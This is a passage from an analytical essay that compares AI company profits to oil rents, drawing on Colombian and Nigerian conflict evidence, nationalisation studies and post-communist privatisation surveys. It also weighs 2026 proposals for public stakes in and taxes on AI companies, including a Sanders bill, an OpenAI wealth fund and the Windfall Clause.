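Revenue can also be something to fight over. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, studied how the world prices of coffee and oil, Colombia's two largest exports, affected its civil war. When the price of coffee fell sharply in the 1990s, wages fell more and violence rose more in municipalities that grew more coffee. When the price of oil rose, local government revenue and violence both rose more in the oil region. World prices depend little on what happens in one Colombian town, so the fighting is unlikely to have caused the price changes.

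A simple model shows why the effects differ. Suppose that an armed group of n fighters expects to seize a share s of the local money worth stealing, R. Joining pays better than working if

sR / n > w,

where w is the yearly wage. For example, if 50 fighters can take 10% of $1 million, each gets $2,000. A farmhand who earns $2,500 does better by staying on the farm. If a fall in the coffee price cuts the wage to $1,500, joining pays better, which Dube and Vargas call the opportunity cost effect. If an oil boom instead doubles the money worth stealing to $2 million, each fighter gets $4,000, and joining pays better even at the old wage. They call this the rapacity effect. A coffee boom also gives thieves more to steal, but coffee takes so much labour that the effect on wages is larger.

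Conexión INTAL's *Cómo impacta el precio de productos básicos en los conflictos sociales* (2015) reports that sugar, banana, palm and tobacco prices affected conflict as coffee prices did, while coal and gold prices affected it as oil prices did. Evidence from across countries supports the wage explanation more strongly than the theft explanation. *Civil War and Commodity Price Shocks* (2020) reports that falling commodity prices cause civil wars. It finds especially strong effects for farm, forest and fishery products, but no statistically significant effect for minerals, metals, oil and gas.

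AI income resembles oil income more than coffee income because it takes few workers to produce. Automation could also lower wages and increase rents in the same place, whereas coffee and oil had these effects in different parts of Colombia. But militias would find AI profits hard to steal. Colombian armed groups could extort oil revenue from a town hall, but an AI company's earnings may be in a bank account on another continent. In a rich democracy, people would mostly compete for the money through lobbying, lawsuits and elections. Violence may be more likely in poor countries with active armed groups, where AI could destroy jobs without bringing in any revenue.

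In this model, as in Collier and Hoeffler's account of civil war, conflict can occur without anyone feeling wronged, so the Colombian evidence favours the rival explanation.

### The Niger Delta

People in the Niger Delta, Nigeria's oil region, made explicit demands about fairness. At independence in 1960, Nigeria's regions kept half of the royalties and rents from their minerals. Later governments cut the producing areas' share to a few per cent, while spills and gas flaring damaged the delta's farmland and fishing grounds. In 1990, leaders of the Ogoni, one of the delta's smaller peoples, issued a bill of rights that demanded political autonomy, a fair share of the income from their land, and protection from further pollution. The military government hanged their best-known spokesman, the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, and eight other men in 1995.

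The Ogoni's complaint was partly about money, but also about who made the decisions and who lived with the damage, so a larger payment alone would not have fully addressed it. Americans who live near data centres make a similar complaint, but unlike the Ogoni, they can often vote on the next project.

Nigeria's 1999 constitution restored the producing states' share of oil revenue to at least 13%, yet the worst violence came later. From 2006, armed groups blew up pipelines, kidnapped oil workers and stole oil. In 2009, the government offered fighters an amnesty with monthly payments and job training, and attacks fell sharply. The amnesty did not clean up the delta or give its people control of the oil, so the fall in attacks suggests that money mattered a great deal to the fighters. But the amnesty rewarded those who could disrupt oil production rather than those who had suffered most from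 it. A government that pays off only the most disruptive opponents of AI could similarly reduce violence without resolving the original grievance.

### The intelligence curse

In 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the rentier argument to AI in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because those people earn money for them and can threaten their hold on power. If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies would have no reason to hire people, and a government that taxed those companies would gain no revenue by educating its citizens. Drago and Laine expect this to be worse than the oil curse because oil runs out and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, whom AI could also replace.

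Drago and Laine would say that the curse was taking hold if rich countries came to depend on AI companies for revenue about as much as Norway or Saudi Arabia depends on oil. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Ordinary tax rules could produce that shift without any new law. Suppose a country has an income of 100, with 60 going to wages taxed at 40% and 40 to profits taxed at 15%. The government collects 24 from wages and 6 from profits, so profits provide a fifth of its revenue. Automation then doubles total income to 200, but wages fall to 50 and profits rise to 150. At the same rates, the government collects 20 from wages and 22.5 from profits. Its revenue has grown by 42%, and more than half now comes from profits.

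*AI and the Economy* (2026) offers the hopeful view that AI could enlarge the tax base and let governments collect more without raising rates. That is true in this example, but the government has also come to depend less on workers, as Drago and Laine point out.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) adopts the analogy and argues that governments should pass a token tax, a levy on the units of text that AI models process, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. A government that relied on token taxes would also be the kind of rentier state the paper warns against, so the tax would need rules that kept the government answerable to people who no longer funded it.

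### How far AI resembles oil

Unlike oil fields, AI companies can move. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that they may shift their activities to places with lower taxes, especially to avoid corporate income taxes or taxes on local AI infrastructure. Bates and Lien's reasoning implies that a government that fears losing these companies will make concessions to them. An oil state can neglect its people because it does not need their money, whereas an AI state might neglect them because it is trying to please AI companies. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) also warns that the growing concentration of capital has increased the technology sector's interest in influencing its regulators.

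Companies' threat to leave is weaker if governments tax AI where people use it. In the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a levy on the value of AI used within a country raises the same amount wherever the servers are. A company would have to give up its customers in that country to escape the levy. This would give a country like Britain some power over American AI companies, as long as its people and businesses could still afford to buy from them.

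AI companies also need people more than oil companies do, at least for now. Their engineers can resign, and their customers can switch to a competitor. Competition could also reduce the rent, because rivals can build better models, whereas oil producers are limited to the deposits they have. Drago and Laine answer that AI will eventually do the engineers' work, and that much of the economy could consist of machines and companies trading with each other. Whether they are right depends on how complete automation becomes, and we cannot learn that from the history of oil.

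Most leading AI companies outside China are in the United States, which had elections and broad taxes long before it had AI. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that relatively democratic countries did not. Voters can also have influence without contributing much revenue. Pensioners pay less tax than workers in most rich democracies and still receive large benefits, partly because so many of them vote. Drago and Laine accept that democracy could prevent similar damage from AI, but doubt that it is secure, and they expect surveillance and autonomous weapons to make revolt a much weaker threat.

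In an online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what good institutions do. Another thought AI-assisted coups and propaganda were more likely than slow economic pressure to take power from people. Someone replied that a coup becomes easier once most people have no economic role. Neither side could cite a country as evidence, because no government yet depends on AI for its revenue.

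AI companies and their shareholders now keep most of the rent from AI, much as foreign oil companies kept most of the rent from oil before the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right about oil, the rentier problem would begin only once governments took a large share of that rent.

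## When governments take wealth back

Host governments had signed the contracts that let foreign oil companies keep so much of the profit. In 1971, the economist Raymond Vernon explained why such contracts tend not to last, and called the pattern the obsolescing bargain. Before a company builds anything, it can invest somewhere else, so a government that wants the investment offers low taxes and firm guarantees. Once the company has drilled wells and laid pipelines, it cannot take them away, so the government can demand a better deal.

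Suppose a company spends $10 billion on an oil field that then earns $2 billion a year after running costs. Before building, the company would refuse any deal that left it less than, say, $1.3 billion a year. Once the field is built, it does better to stay than to leave as long as it keeps any of the earnings, so the government can raise its take from $700 million a year to almost $2 billion.

A data centre's building and power lines are as immovable as an oil field, but its chips go out of date within a few years. An owner who expects a government to break its promises can stop replacing them. AI companies may therefore keep more bargaining power after they invest than oil companies did, as long as they can operate elsewhere.

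### When governments nationalise oil

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin's *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011) found that governments are more likely to nationalise when oil prices are high and political institutions are weak. Their VoxEU article, *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism*, describes the data, which cover 73 nationalisations of foreign-owned oil producers between 1960 and 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when prices were at historic highs. Nationalisations almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and began again when prices recovered.

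Governments were also more likely to nationalise if they were less democratic or faced fewer checks on their power. This was true even within the same country over time, so lasting differences between countries such as Venezuela and Norway cannot explain it. The evidence on prices is weaker because every country faces the same world price. Most of this evidence therefore comes from a single boom, soon after many of these countries had gained independence.

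Instead of seizing an oil company, a government could impose a tax that rises with the oil price. This would capture the windfall and leave the field with the company that runs it best. But the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer, so no outside party can make it keep its promises. Suppose that seizing a field would cost the government 100 in future revenue, because the state would run the field worse. The government would lose money by seizing the field if the foreign company were keeping 60 of this year's profit, but would gain 20 if a jump in the oil price raised that amount to 120.

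A government that cared only about money would also nationalise oil companies during a price boom, which favours money over perceived unfairness as the explanation. Democracies were less likely to nationalise, even though public opinion of oil companies should count for most there. However, a boom also turns ordinary profits into windfalls, so it could make seizure both more profitable and easier to justify.

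Governments can also take control without formally seizing anything. In 2006, Shell sold Gazprom a controlling stake in the Sakhalin-2 project after a Russian environmental agency threatened the project's licence. A government that wanted part of an AI company could put similar pressure on it by threatening its permits for power or data.

### A simple model of seizure

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Owners hold wealth W and share a fraction s of it with the public. A group with the power to seize the wealth, such as a government, compares that share with what it would get by taking everything. Seizure destroys a fraction d of the wealth, for instance because skilled staff leave. The takers also lose an amount C to lawsuits, sanctions and resistance. C rises with the perceived legitimacy of the wealth, because judges, soldiers and voters are more willing to defend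 a fortune they think is rightful.

The takers get sW if they accept the owners' offer and (1 − d)W − C if they seize the wealth. Seizure therefore does not pay if

s ≥ 1 − d − C/W.

The table shows the smallest share that prevents seizure when d is 0.4. In the last column, the takers believe there is only a 60% chance that the owners will pay, so they value each promised dollar at 60 cents.

| Wealth (W) | Cost of seizing it (C) | Share needed if the takers trust the promise | Share needed if they believe it with probability 0.6 |
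|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 50% |
| 200 | 30 | 45% | 75% |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 57% | 95% |

If the fortune doubles from 100 to 200 and C stays at 30, the owners have to hand over 90 instead of 30, but they keep 110 instead of 70. A share that was enough to protect a small AI fortune might therefore be too little to protect a large one, even if people thought no worse of its owners.

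Trust matters more than legitimacy when the fortune is very large. At a wealth of 1,000, doubling C from 30 to 60 lowers the share needed by only three percentage points if the takers trust the promise, and by five if they believe it with probability 0.6. Raising that probability from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the share needed from 95% to 63%.

However, C may not stay fixed. Mahdavi (2014) argues that a government suffers much less for nationalising when other countries are doing it too. If one country took over an AI company and suffered little for it, others might follow. C could also rise with W, because richer owners can afford more lobbyists and guards. A higher s might raise C too, because generous sharing may make a fortune seem more legitimate.

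The model treats the takers as one group that receives all the proceeds, but officials may keep the money, so they could gain from a seizure that leaves the public worse off. The model also leaves out the effect on investment, since owners who expect to hand over half of their wealth may build less. And it assumes that takers care only about what they receive, though people who think a fortune is stolen may want to take it back even at a loss to themselves.

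### Promises that neither side can keep

The doubt in the last column of the table is called the commitment problem. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why a rich elite may be unable to buy off a revolt even when it is willing to pay. Poor people can threaten the elite only occasionally, for example during a war or an economic crisis. The elite will promise them money then, but everybody knows it will have little reason to keep paying once the threat has passed.

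Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extend the vote when occasional payments to the poor would not prevent a revolt, because voters can keep demanding a share in quiet years. Suppose the rich earn 100 a year and a revolt would bring the poor 30 a year permanently. If the poor can threaten revolt in only one year in four, the rich will pay only in those years. Even if the rich gave up their whole income each time, the poor would average 25 a year and would do better to revolt.

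By the same reasoning, workers who expect automation to weaken their strikes should now demand something that owners would find hard to take back. One example would be the public stakes in AI companies that some politicians propose.

Owners cannot rely on a government's promises either. Guriev, Sonin and Kolotilin's *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, an earlier version of the nationalisation study, models a government that cannot commit to leave an oil company alone and a company that cannot commit to pay high taxes.

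Oil companies partly protect themselves against seizure by delaying investment, production and tax payments. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *I'll pay you later*, studied 2,620 oil and gas fields that the seven largest multinationals owned or operated in 49 countries. In countries with weak checks on the government, all three came about two years later than elsewhere. A government that seizes such a field early gets little and loses the larger payments still to come. The delay was about four years when a company first entered a country with weak institutions, and it disappeared after about 20 years of dealing with the same government. Two sides that distrust each other can therefore build a working relationship without a court to enforce it, but it may take decades.

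Woodruff (2009) argues that constitutional protection for property, though it looks like a faster solution, can backfire because keeping property secure regularly requires changes to the rules that govern it. A constitutional ban on new taxes on capital might reassure AI investors today but prevent the compromise that would have protected them from angry voters ten years later.

### What seizure and the fear of it cost

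The destruction in the model has a basis in fact. *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of “News”* (Çakır Melek, 2014) found significant productivity losses in oil-producing countries that nationalised in the 1970s, and it singled out Venezuela.

Fear of seizure is also expensive, even though seizure is rare. Paltseva and colleagues cite research showing that developing countries expropriated fewer than 5% of foreign-owned firms between 1960 and 1976, the peak years for expropriation. They calculate that, at a 10% interest rate, the two-year delay makes an average field worth about 8% less. The host government loses the equivalent of about $80 million in tax on each field, even if it never intended to seize anything.

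Investors also react when a government takes someone else's property. In mid-2003, Russian authorities arrested Platon Lebedev, a major shareholder in the oil company Yukos. Frye reports in *Original Sin, Good Works, and Property Rights in Russia* (2006) that $7.6 billion of capital fled the country in the third quarter of that year. In the previous quarter, more capital had entered Russia than left it, for only the second time since 1992. The economy still grew by 7.1% in 2004, helped by rising oil prices.

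How much value a seizure destroys depends on what the government takes and how. Saudi Arabia bought out the American owners of its main oil company in stages, finishing in 1980, and kept many of the foreign staff. A government that took shares in an AI company and left its managers alone would probably destroy less value than one that tried to run it directly and lost the company's engineers.

### Who wanted privatisation reversed

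After communism collapsed, governments in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union sold or gave away thousands of state companies within a few years. A few people became enormously rich from assets that had officially belonged to everyone. These privatizations are one of the best historical tests of whether people come to accept a sudden fortune whose origin they distrust.

In 2006, interviewers asked roughly 1,000 people in each of 28 post-communist countries what should happen to most privatised companies. The averages in the table come from *Everyone Hates Privatization, but Why?* (Denisova, Eller and colleagues, 2011), a draft of an article published in 2012.

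| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Leave them with their owners | 19% |
| Leave them with their owners if the owners pay what the assets are worth | 35% |
| Return them to the state for good | 29% |
| Return them to the state, then privatise them again more transparently | 17% |

*Who Wants To Revise Privatization?* (Denisova, Eller and colleagues, 2009) found that nearly half of respondents across 28 countries wanted to take privatized companies away from their owners, a decade or more after most of the sales. Support ranged from 24.8% in the Czech Republic to 67.8% in Azerbaijan, and exceeded half in 11 countries.

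But only 29% wanted permanent state ownership. Another 52% accepted private ownership but wanted the existing owners to pay more or the state to sell the companies again. Denisova and colleagues interpret these answers as doubts about the legitimacy of privatisation. The survey did not ask for reasons, however, so some of these people may have wanted the extra revenue. If the interpretation is right, more people objected to how the owners had got their companies than to private ownership itself.

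Self-interest explains part of the hostility. Low-skilled workers, who had less to gain from a market economy, were five percentage points more likely than others to want permanent state ownership. Each additional year of wage cuts or unpaid wages lowered the chance of accepting the existing owners by 0.6 percentage points, and people who had needed to sell household goods were also less willing to accept them. Hardship seemed to increase both support for state ownership and doubts about the owners' legitimacy, as the rival explanation predicts.

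Wealthier people also tended to think privatisation illegitimate, although they preferred private ownership, and hardship cannot explain their view. More educated people had similar doubts, perhaps because they knew more about how the sales had worked. A country's income inequality was not significantly related to support for taking the companies back. That comparison covered only 27 countries, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the result fits the view that people cared about where the fortunes came from as well as their size.

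Political institutions also mattered. Denisova and colleagues estimate that in Uzbekistan, the country with the fewest checks on its ruler, about 70% of people supported taking companies back, whatever their skills. In countries with the strongest checks, support was about 25% among entrepreneurs and professionals and 40% among everyone else. They suggest that skilled people support private ownership only where corrupt officials cannot take what they earn. They caution that causation could run the other way, since a badly run privatisation may damage a country's institutions.

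### What became of the vouchers

Several post-communist governments tried to make privatisation fair by giving everyone a share. From 1992, adults in Czechoslovakia could buy a book of vouchers for about a week's pay and exchange them for shares in state companies. In Russia, every citizen, including children, could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles.

Most Czechs handed their vouchers to investment funds, and some fund managers stripped the assets of the companies they came to control. Many Russians sold their vouchers cheaply, because they needed cash and had no way to judge what the companies were worth. Others put them into funds that later collapsed. Managers and employees got the majority of shares in most Russian companies, and managers often bought their workers' shares. In 1995 and 1996, the government let a few well-connected bankers acquire some of the best oil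 and metals companies, including Yukos, in auctions widely thought to be rigged.

Suppose 100 villagers each receive one share in a local mine, and 80 of them sell to the same buyer for $10 each. If a share is later worth $1,000, the buyer has turned $800 into $80,000. Everyone started equal and nobody had to sell, but the sellers may still feel cheated, especially if the buyer knew what the mine was worth. A ban on selling would have prevented this, but it would have stopped a hungry family from raising money when they most needed it.

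Denisova and colleagues found that support for taking back privatised companies was generally unrelated to whether a country had used vouchers, though they warn that a single label describes each country's method poorly. The Czech Republic relied heavily on vouchers, and its people were the least hostile to the companies' new owners. Russia also used vouchers, yet 52% of Russians in a separate 2006 survey agreed that most private assets should be nationalised. An equal distribution at the start did not ensure that people would accept the later result.

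### Whether good works can redeem a fortune

Frye tested whether owners can make up for a privatisation that broke the law. In 2005, he asked 660 Russian businesspeople about imaginary companies whose privatisation had involved minor or major violations. He randomly varied whether the owner had since provided public goods for the region and whether they had used the company's assets well. Frye counted respondents as seeing the owner's property rights as legitimate if they opposed a review of the privatisation.

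Both kinds of good works made owners seem more legitimate, but the businesspeople still judged companies with major violations more harshly. Each businessperson had judged violations of both levels of severity, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. In October 2006, Frye repeated the experiment with a national sample of the public and randomly varied the severity of the violation. This time, severity made a significant difference only when the owner had not provided public goods. Good works may therefore remove the extra stigma of serious lawbreaking, although the public considered privatised property less legitimate overall than the businesspeople did.

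Yukos ran a highly visible campaign of good works to improve its image, but the government still jailed its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, and most of its assets ended up with a state oil company. Frye suggests that no amount of good works might have been enough because the public disliked the owners so much. But Khodorkovsky had also financed opposition parties, which many other rich Russians avoided doing. In terms of the model, public hostility made the seizure easy, and politics probably determined whose company the government took.

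Denisova and colleagues describe how owners' fears and public doubts about their legitimacy can reinforce each other. Owners who fear that the state will take their companies invest less, and the public then sees even less reason to let them keep the property. In corrupt countries such as Russia and Ukraine, politicians have used public resentment to pass assets to themselves or their supporters, whose ownership is no more legitimate. Suspicion can also spread to people who did nothing wrong. Carnegie Moscow Center reports that doubts about who rightfully owns Russia's major assets have often made people hostile to private business in general.

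Kapelyushnikov (2008), in *Ownership without legitimacy?*, is more hopeful. He considers this diffuse illegitimacy a flaw that every post-communist country started with, but thinks it need not prevent economic success and that large owners can gradually overcome it by dealing fairly with the rest of society. That is harder to do with a single donation. The public also has difficulty telling whether a company gives voluntarily or because the government expects it to. When researchers asked 210 Russian business leaders, officials and academics why companies took part in social programmes, many cited pressure from the authorities.

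### Distrust of the rich and support for taxing them

American evidence suggests that dishonesty may turn people against a fortune more than luck does. For *Meet the Oligarchs*, Di Tella, Dubra and Lagomarsino (2016) recruited about 9,200 Americans online. Some read a flattering passage about business leaders such as Bill Gates. Others read about executives' crimes and saw a photograph of Ken Lay, the former head of the energy company Enron. Those who read about the crimes wanted the tax rate on the top 1% to be 1.2 percentage points higher, a difference equal to 14% of the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

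The effect was larger, at 2.4 points, among people who had also read something that lowered their trust in government, according to the published version of *Meet the Oligarchs* (2021). This is surprising, because we might expect people who distrust the government to give it less money. Di Tella and colleagues think that voters use taxes to punish corrupt business leaders as well as to redistribute income. But the passages portrayed business leaders either as honest and competent or as neither, so we cannot tell which quality mattered.

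In *Billionaire Superstar*, Perez-Truglia and Yusof (2024) found that people can think less of a billionaire without wanting to tax him more. They gave some of their 9,013 American participants evidence that a particular billionaire owed his fortune to more than honest hard work, such as an interview in which Jeff Bezos credited luck. These people admired the billionaire less, but the top tax rate they preferred hardly changed. The 81 experts the researchers consulted had expected it to rise substantially. Telling people that billionaires pay a lower tax rate than typical Americans made them more likely to call billionaires' taxes unfairly low, yet it reduced the top rate they preferred by 3.9 points, an effect the experts also predicted wrongly. Perez-Truglia and Yusof think people are reluctant to go far above the rate they believe is normal.

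The two studies may be compatible if people forgive luck when they think skill and effort also played a part, but do not forgive crime. An AI founder who admitted to being lucky would then risk little, while one caught bribing officials would risk more. Spectators treated lottery winners differently, but skill had played no part in those wins. In any case, a change of one or two points in a preferred tax rate is far from support for seizing a company.

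### Takings that corrected an injustice

Some of history's largest expropriations ended a wrong. When the United States abolished slavery in 1865, nearly all slaveholders lost what the law had treated as their property, without compensation. Britain had paid its slaveholders £20 million in the 1830s and given nothing to the people they had enslaved. Few people today would say the United States should have paid slaveholders too, since most believe the slaveholders' claim was never rightful.

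Supporters of oil nationalisation made a similar argument about colonial contracts. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951. The year before, the British government had collected more in tax from the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company than Iran had received in royalties. Paltseva and colleagues quote British officials who claimed "a duty to stay and use force to protect our interest". In 1953, the CIA and British intelligence backed a coup against Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. Breaking a contract is weaker evidence of bad faith if the contract survives only because a foreign power will overthrow any government that changes it.

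A lower risk of foreign intervention helps explain why governments nationalised oil in the 1970s rather than earlier. By then, American, British and French military interventions had fallen from about 2.5 a year to one. Many governments had thought the old contracts unjust long before they could safely break them, and that sense of injustice helps explain why they wanted to nationalise.

Redistribution can fail even when the complaint behind it is just. In 2000, a few thousand white farmers held much of Zimbabwe's best land, which colonial governments had taken from black Zimbabweans. The government seized most of these farms, but many of the best went to officials and their allies, and farm output collapsed. After the Second World War, South Korea and Taiwan forced landlords to sell land cheaply to the tenants who were already farming it. Output did not collapse there, partly because the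 new owners knew how to farm the land.

Many writers and artists say that AI companies built their models from work the companies never paid for. This complaint, too, is about how a fortune was made, and a court or legislature might accept it. But if the state seized the companies and gave them to its own allies, the people whose work trained the models would be no better off.

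## Public stakes in AI companies and special taxes on their gains

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders based a bill on the complaint about unpaid work. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes AI as a public resource built from humanity's books, code, art and conversations, and accuses a few oligarchs of having "essentially stolen" people's creative work. It would make every large AI company give the public half of its shares. Three other proposals that year were more modest. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, AI companies and the Trump administration discussed small voluntary stakes, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested new taxes.

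| Proposal | Who would give what | Who would control it | How a later government could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Large AI companies, half of their shares | A federal commission | Congress could repeal the tax and sell or return the shares |
| OpenAI's fund | Left for policymakers and companies to agree | Not settled | Depends on the law that creates it |
| Voluntary stakes | AI companies, perhaps 1% to 5% of their shares | Not settled | A president might be able to give the shares back without a vote |
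| Amodei's essay | AI companies or investors, higher taxes | Congress, through the budget | Congress could cut the tax |

### Half of every large AI company

Sanders's bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. The company would pay in new shares instead of cash. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. Its owners would keep their old shares, which would then make up half of the company. Companies that also have other businesses would get 90 days to split off the AI part.

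Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the company would also have to give the government a free share for every share it later issued to investors or staff, which could discourage investment. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. The government would get half of the data centre's value without contributing anything, so the data centre would have to be worth more than $20 billion for existing private shareholders to gain. If the company instead borrowed the $10 billion or used its own profits, the government would bear half of the cost, and those shareholders would gain from any data centre worth more than $10 billion. Large companies could therefore avoid much of the problem, but young ones with no profits and little credit could not.

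The threshold creates another problem for young companies. If a company worth $4 billion sells $199 million of AI services a year, selling another $2 million would cost its owners $2 billion. The company might therefore turn customers away or sell itself to a larger company.

Policy analysts quoted by The Center Square said Sanders's bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and push AI work offshore. Under the bill, a company that moved its headquarters abroad would still count as American if its old shareholders owned most of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it did a good deal of business there. But that rule would not stop founders from starting their next company in another country.

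Whether the tax amounts to expropriation is disputed. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose proposal Sanders adopted, points out that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The ruling is a good precedent for taxes paid in kind, but Maryland took a tenth of the empty shells, and a court might see taking half of a company differently. Investors would also wonder whether Congress, having taken half, would later take more.

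A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose the government's representatives on each company's board. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by the leaders of the House and Senate, and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. Citizens would have no vote on how it used the shares.

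Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year at first. Reason's headline, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), wrongly gives this as a monthly sum, which would cost about $4 trillion a year. His office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. The government would lose no money that it had paid in, but it would own half of the shares, so the payments would halve if the shares halved in value.

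Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists Sanders as the only sponsor and shows no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

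### Smaller stakes and ordinary taxes

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in its April 2026 paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth, and could invest in a wide range of long-term assets. The paper left open who would pay for the fund. Sam Altman called the paper a starting point, not a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

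Altman had also been privately pitching a government stake to officials before Sanders announced his bill. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* first reported the talks. The companies would give the government the shares for free, and industry sources in Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) guessed that the stake would be between 1% and 5%. By July OpenAI was discussing 5%, although Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same percentage.

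A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. That is about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, as Sanders's would, the OpenAI stake would provide about $6 per person a year. A 5% stake in all the companies that Sanders would tax would provide about $100.

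Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for public stakes in AI companies. The nearest precedent is the government's acquisition of about a tenth of Intel in August 2025, in return for grants. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The shares had roughly quadrupled in value by the time NOTUS reported on the AI talks, so the deal has made money for taxpayers but given them little say in the company.

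Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect AI deals to follow the same pattern, with nonvoting shares and terms that officials negotiate in private. They call voluntary stakes a form of corruption, in which companies bribe the president to hold off regulation. They designed the rival plan, so they have a reason to think badly of this one. Their concern that the stakes may not be permanent is harder to dismiss, because an administration could unwind a contract without consulting anyone.

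In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei would fund long-term income support by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. His section on taxes does not propose a public stake. He mentions universal capital accounts as another possibility, and Anthropic (2026) says in its economic policy framework that every working-age adult could eventually have one. Shares in AI companies could help fund the accounts. The amount of equity is left open, which matters because other proposals range from 1% to 50%.

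Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the supporters of an AI wealth fund, but this overstates what the company had proposed. His staff cite an Anthropic page that collects policy ideas for different scenarios, where the company says the ideas are not necessarily its own positions.

### Two earlier versions

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The company would sign before anyone knew who would earn such profits, when the promise would cost little. In their illustrative schedule, a company would give away none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

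If world output is $120 trillion, a company that earns $100 billion would owe nothing. One that earns $2.4 trillion would owe

0.01 × $1.08 trillion + 0.20 × $1.2 trillion ≈ $251 billion,

or about a tenth of its profit.

No leading AI company publicly signed such a clause. OpenAI had made a similar promise in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money and assigned anything beyond that to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the limit when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about 26% of the shares instead. The nonprofit may do well out of the exchange, but the restructuring shows that a company can renegotiate its own promise when large profits begin to look possible.

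Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed a compulsory version, the American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would pay 2.5% of their value in shares, landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash, and every adult citizen would receive an equal portion. Congress did not adopt the proposal. The tax would halve the original owners' stake in a company in about 27 years, whereas Sanders would take half at once. The 5% Altman offered in 2026 equals about two years of the tax he proposed in 2021.

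### What the polls measure

Verasight, a polling company, surveyed 1,690 American adults in June 2026 and found that 69% supported a public stake in AI companies. Support was 64% when the question named Sanders. But a CNBC poll found that Americans were wary of government ownership.

People could give both answers without contradicting themselves. "The public" suggests the respondents themselves, while "the government" suggests officials, whom few Americans trust to make decisions about AI. Small changes in wording can also shift answers substantially even when the meaning stays the same. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg found that 75% of Americans with an opinion would not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 54% would "forbid" them.

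Naming a politician tells people which political side a proposal comes from. The average effect can be much smaller than the effect within one party. For example, if Sanders's name raised support by 5 points among Democrats and lowered it by 15 among an equal number of Republicans, overall support would fall by only 5 points. The fall in the Verasight poll could also be partly due to chance. If half the sample heard each version, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.5 points.

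The order of questions matters too, particularly when an earlier one brings a rule of fairness to mind. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters. The share who said yes was 36% when this question came first and 73% when it followed one about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. Support for taking AI companies' shares might likewise be higher in a poll that began by asking whether the companies should have paid for their training data than in one that began with questions about government waste.

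Neither poll can predict a vote after a long campaign. Swiss voters rejected the higher tax on capital income, and opponents of an AI tax would also warn about investment and jobs. But 64% support is a strong starting point, especially with a divisive politician's name attached, and the idea has attracted some Republicans.

### Heavy taxes as compensation

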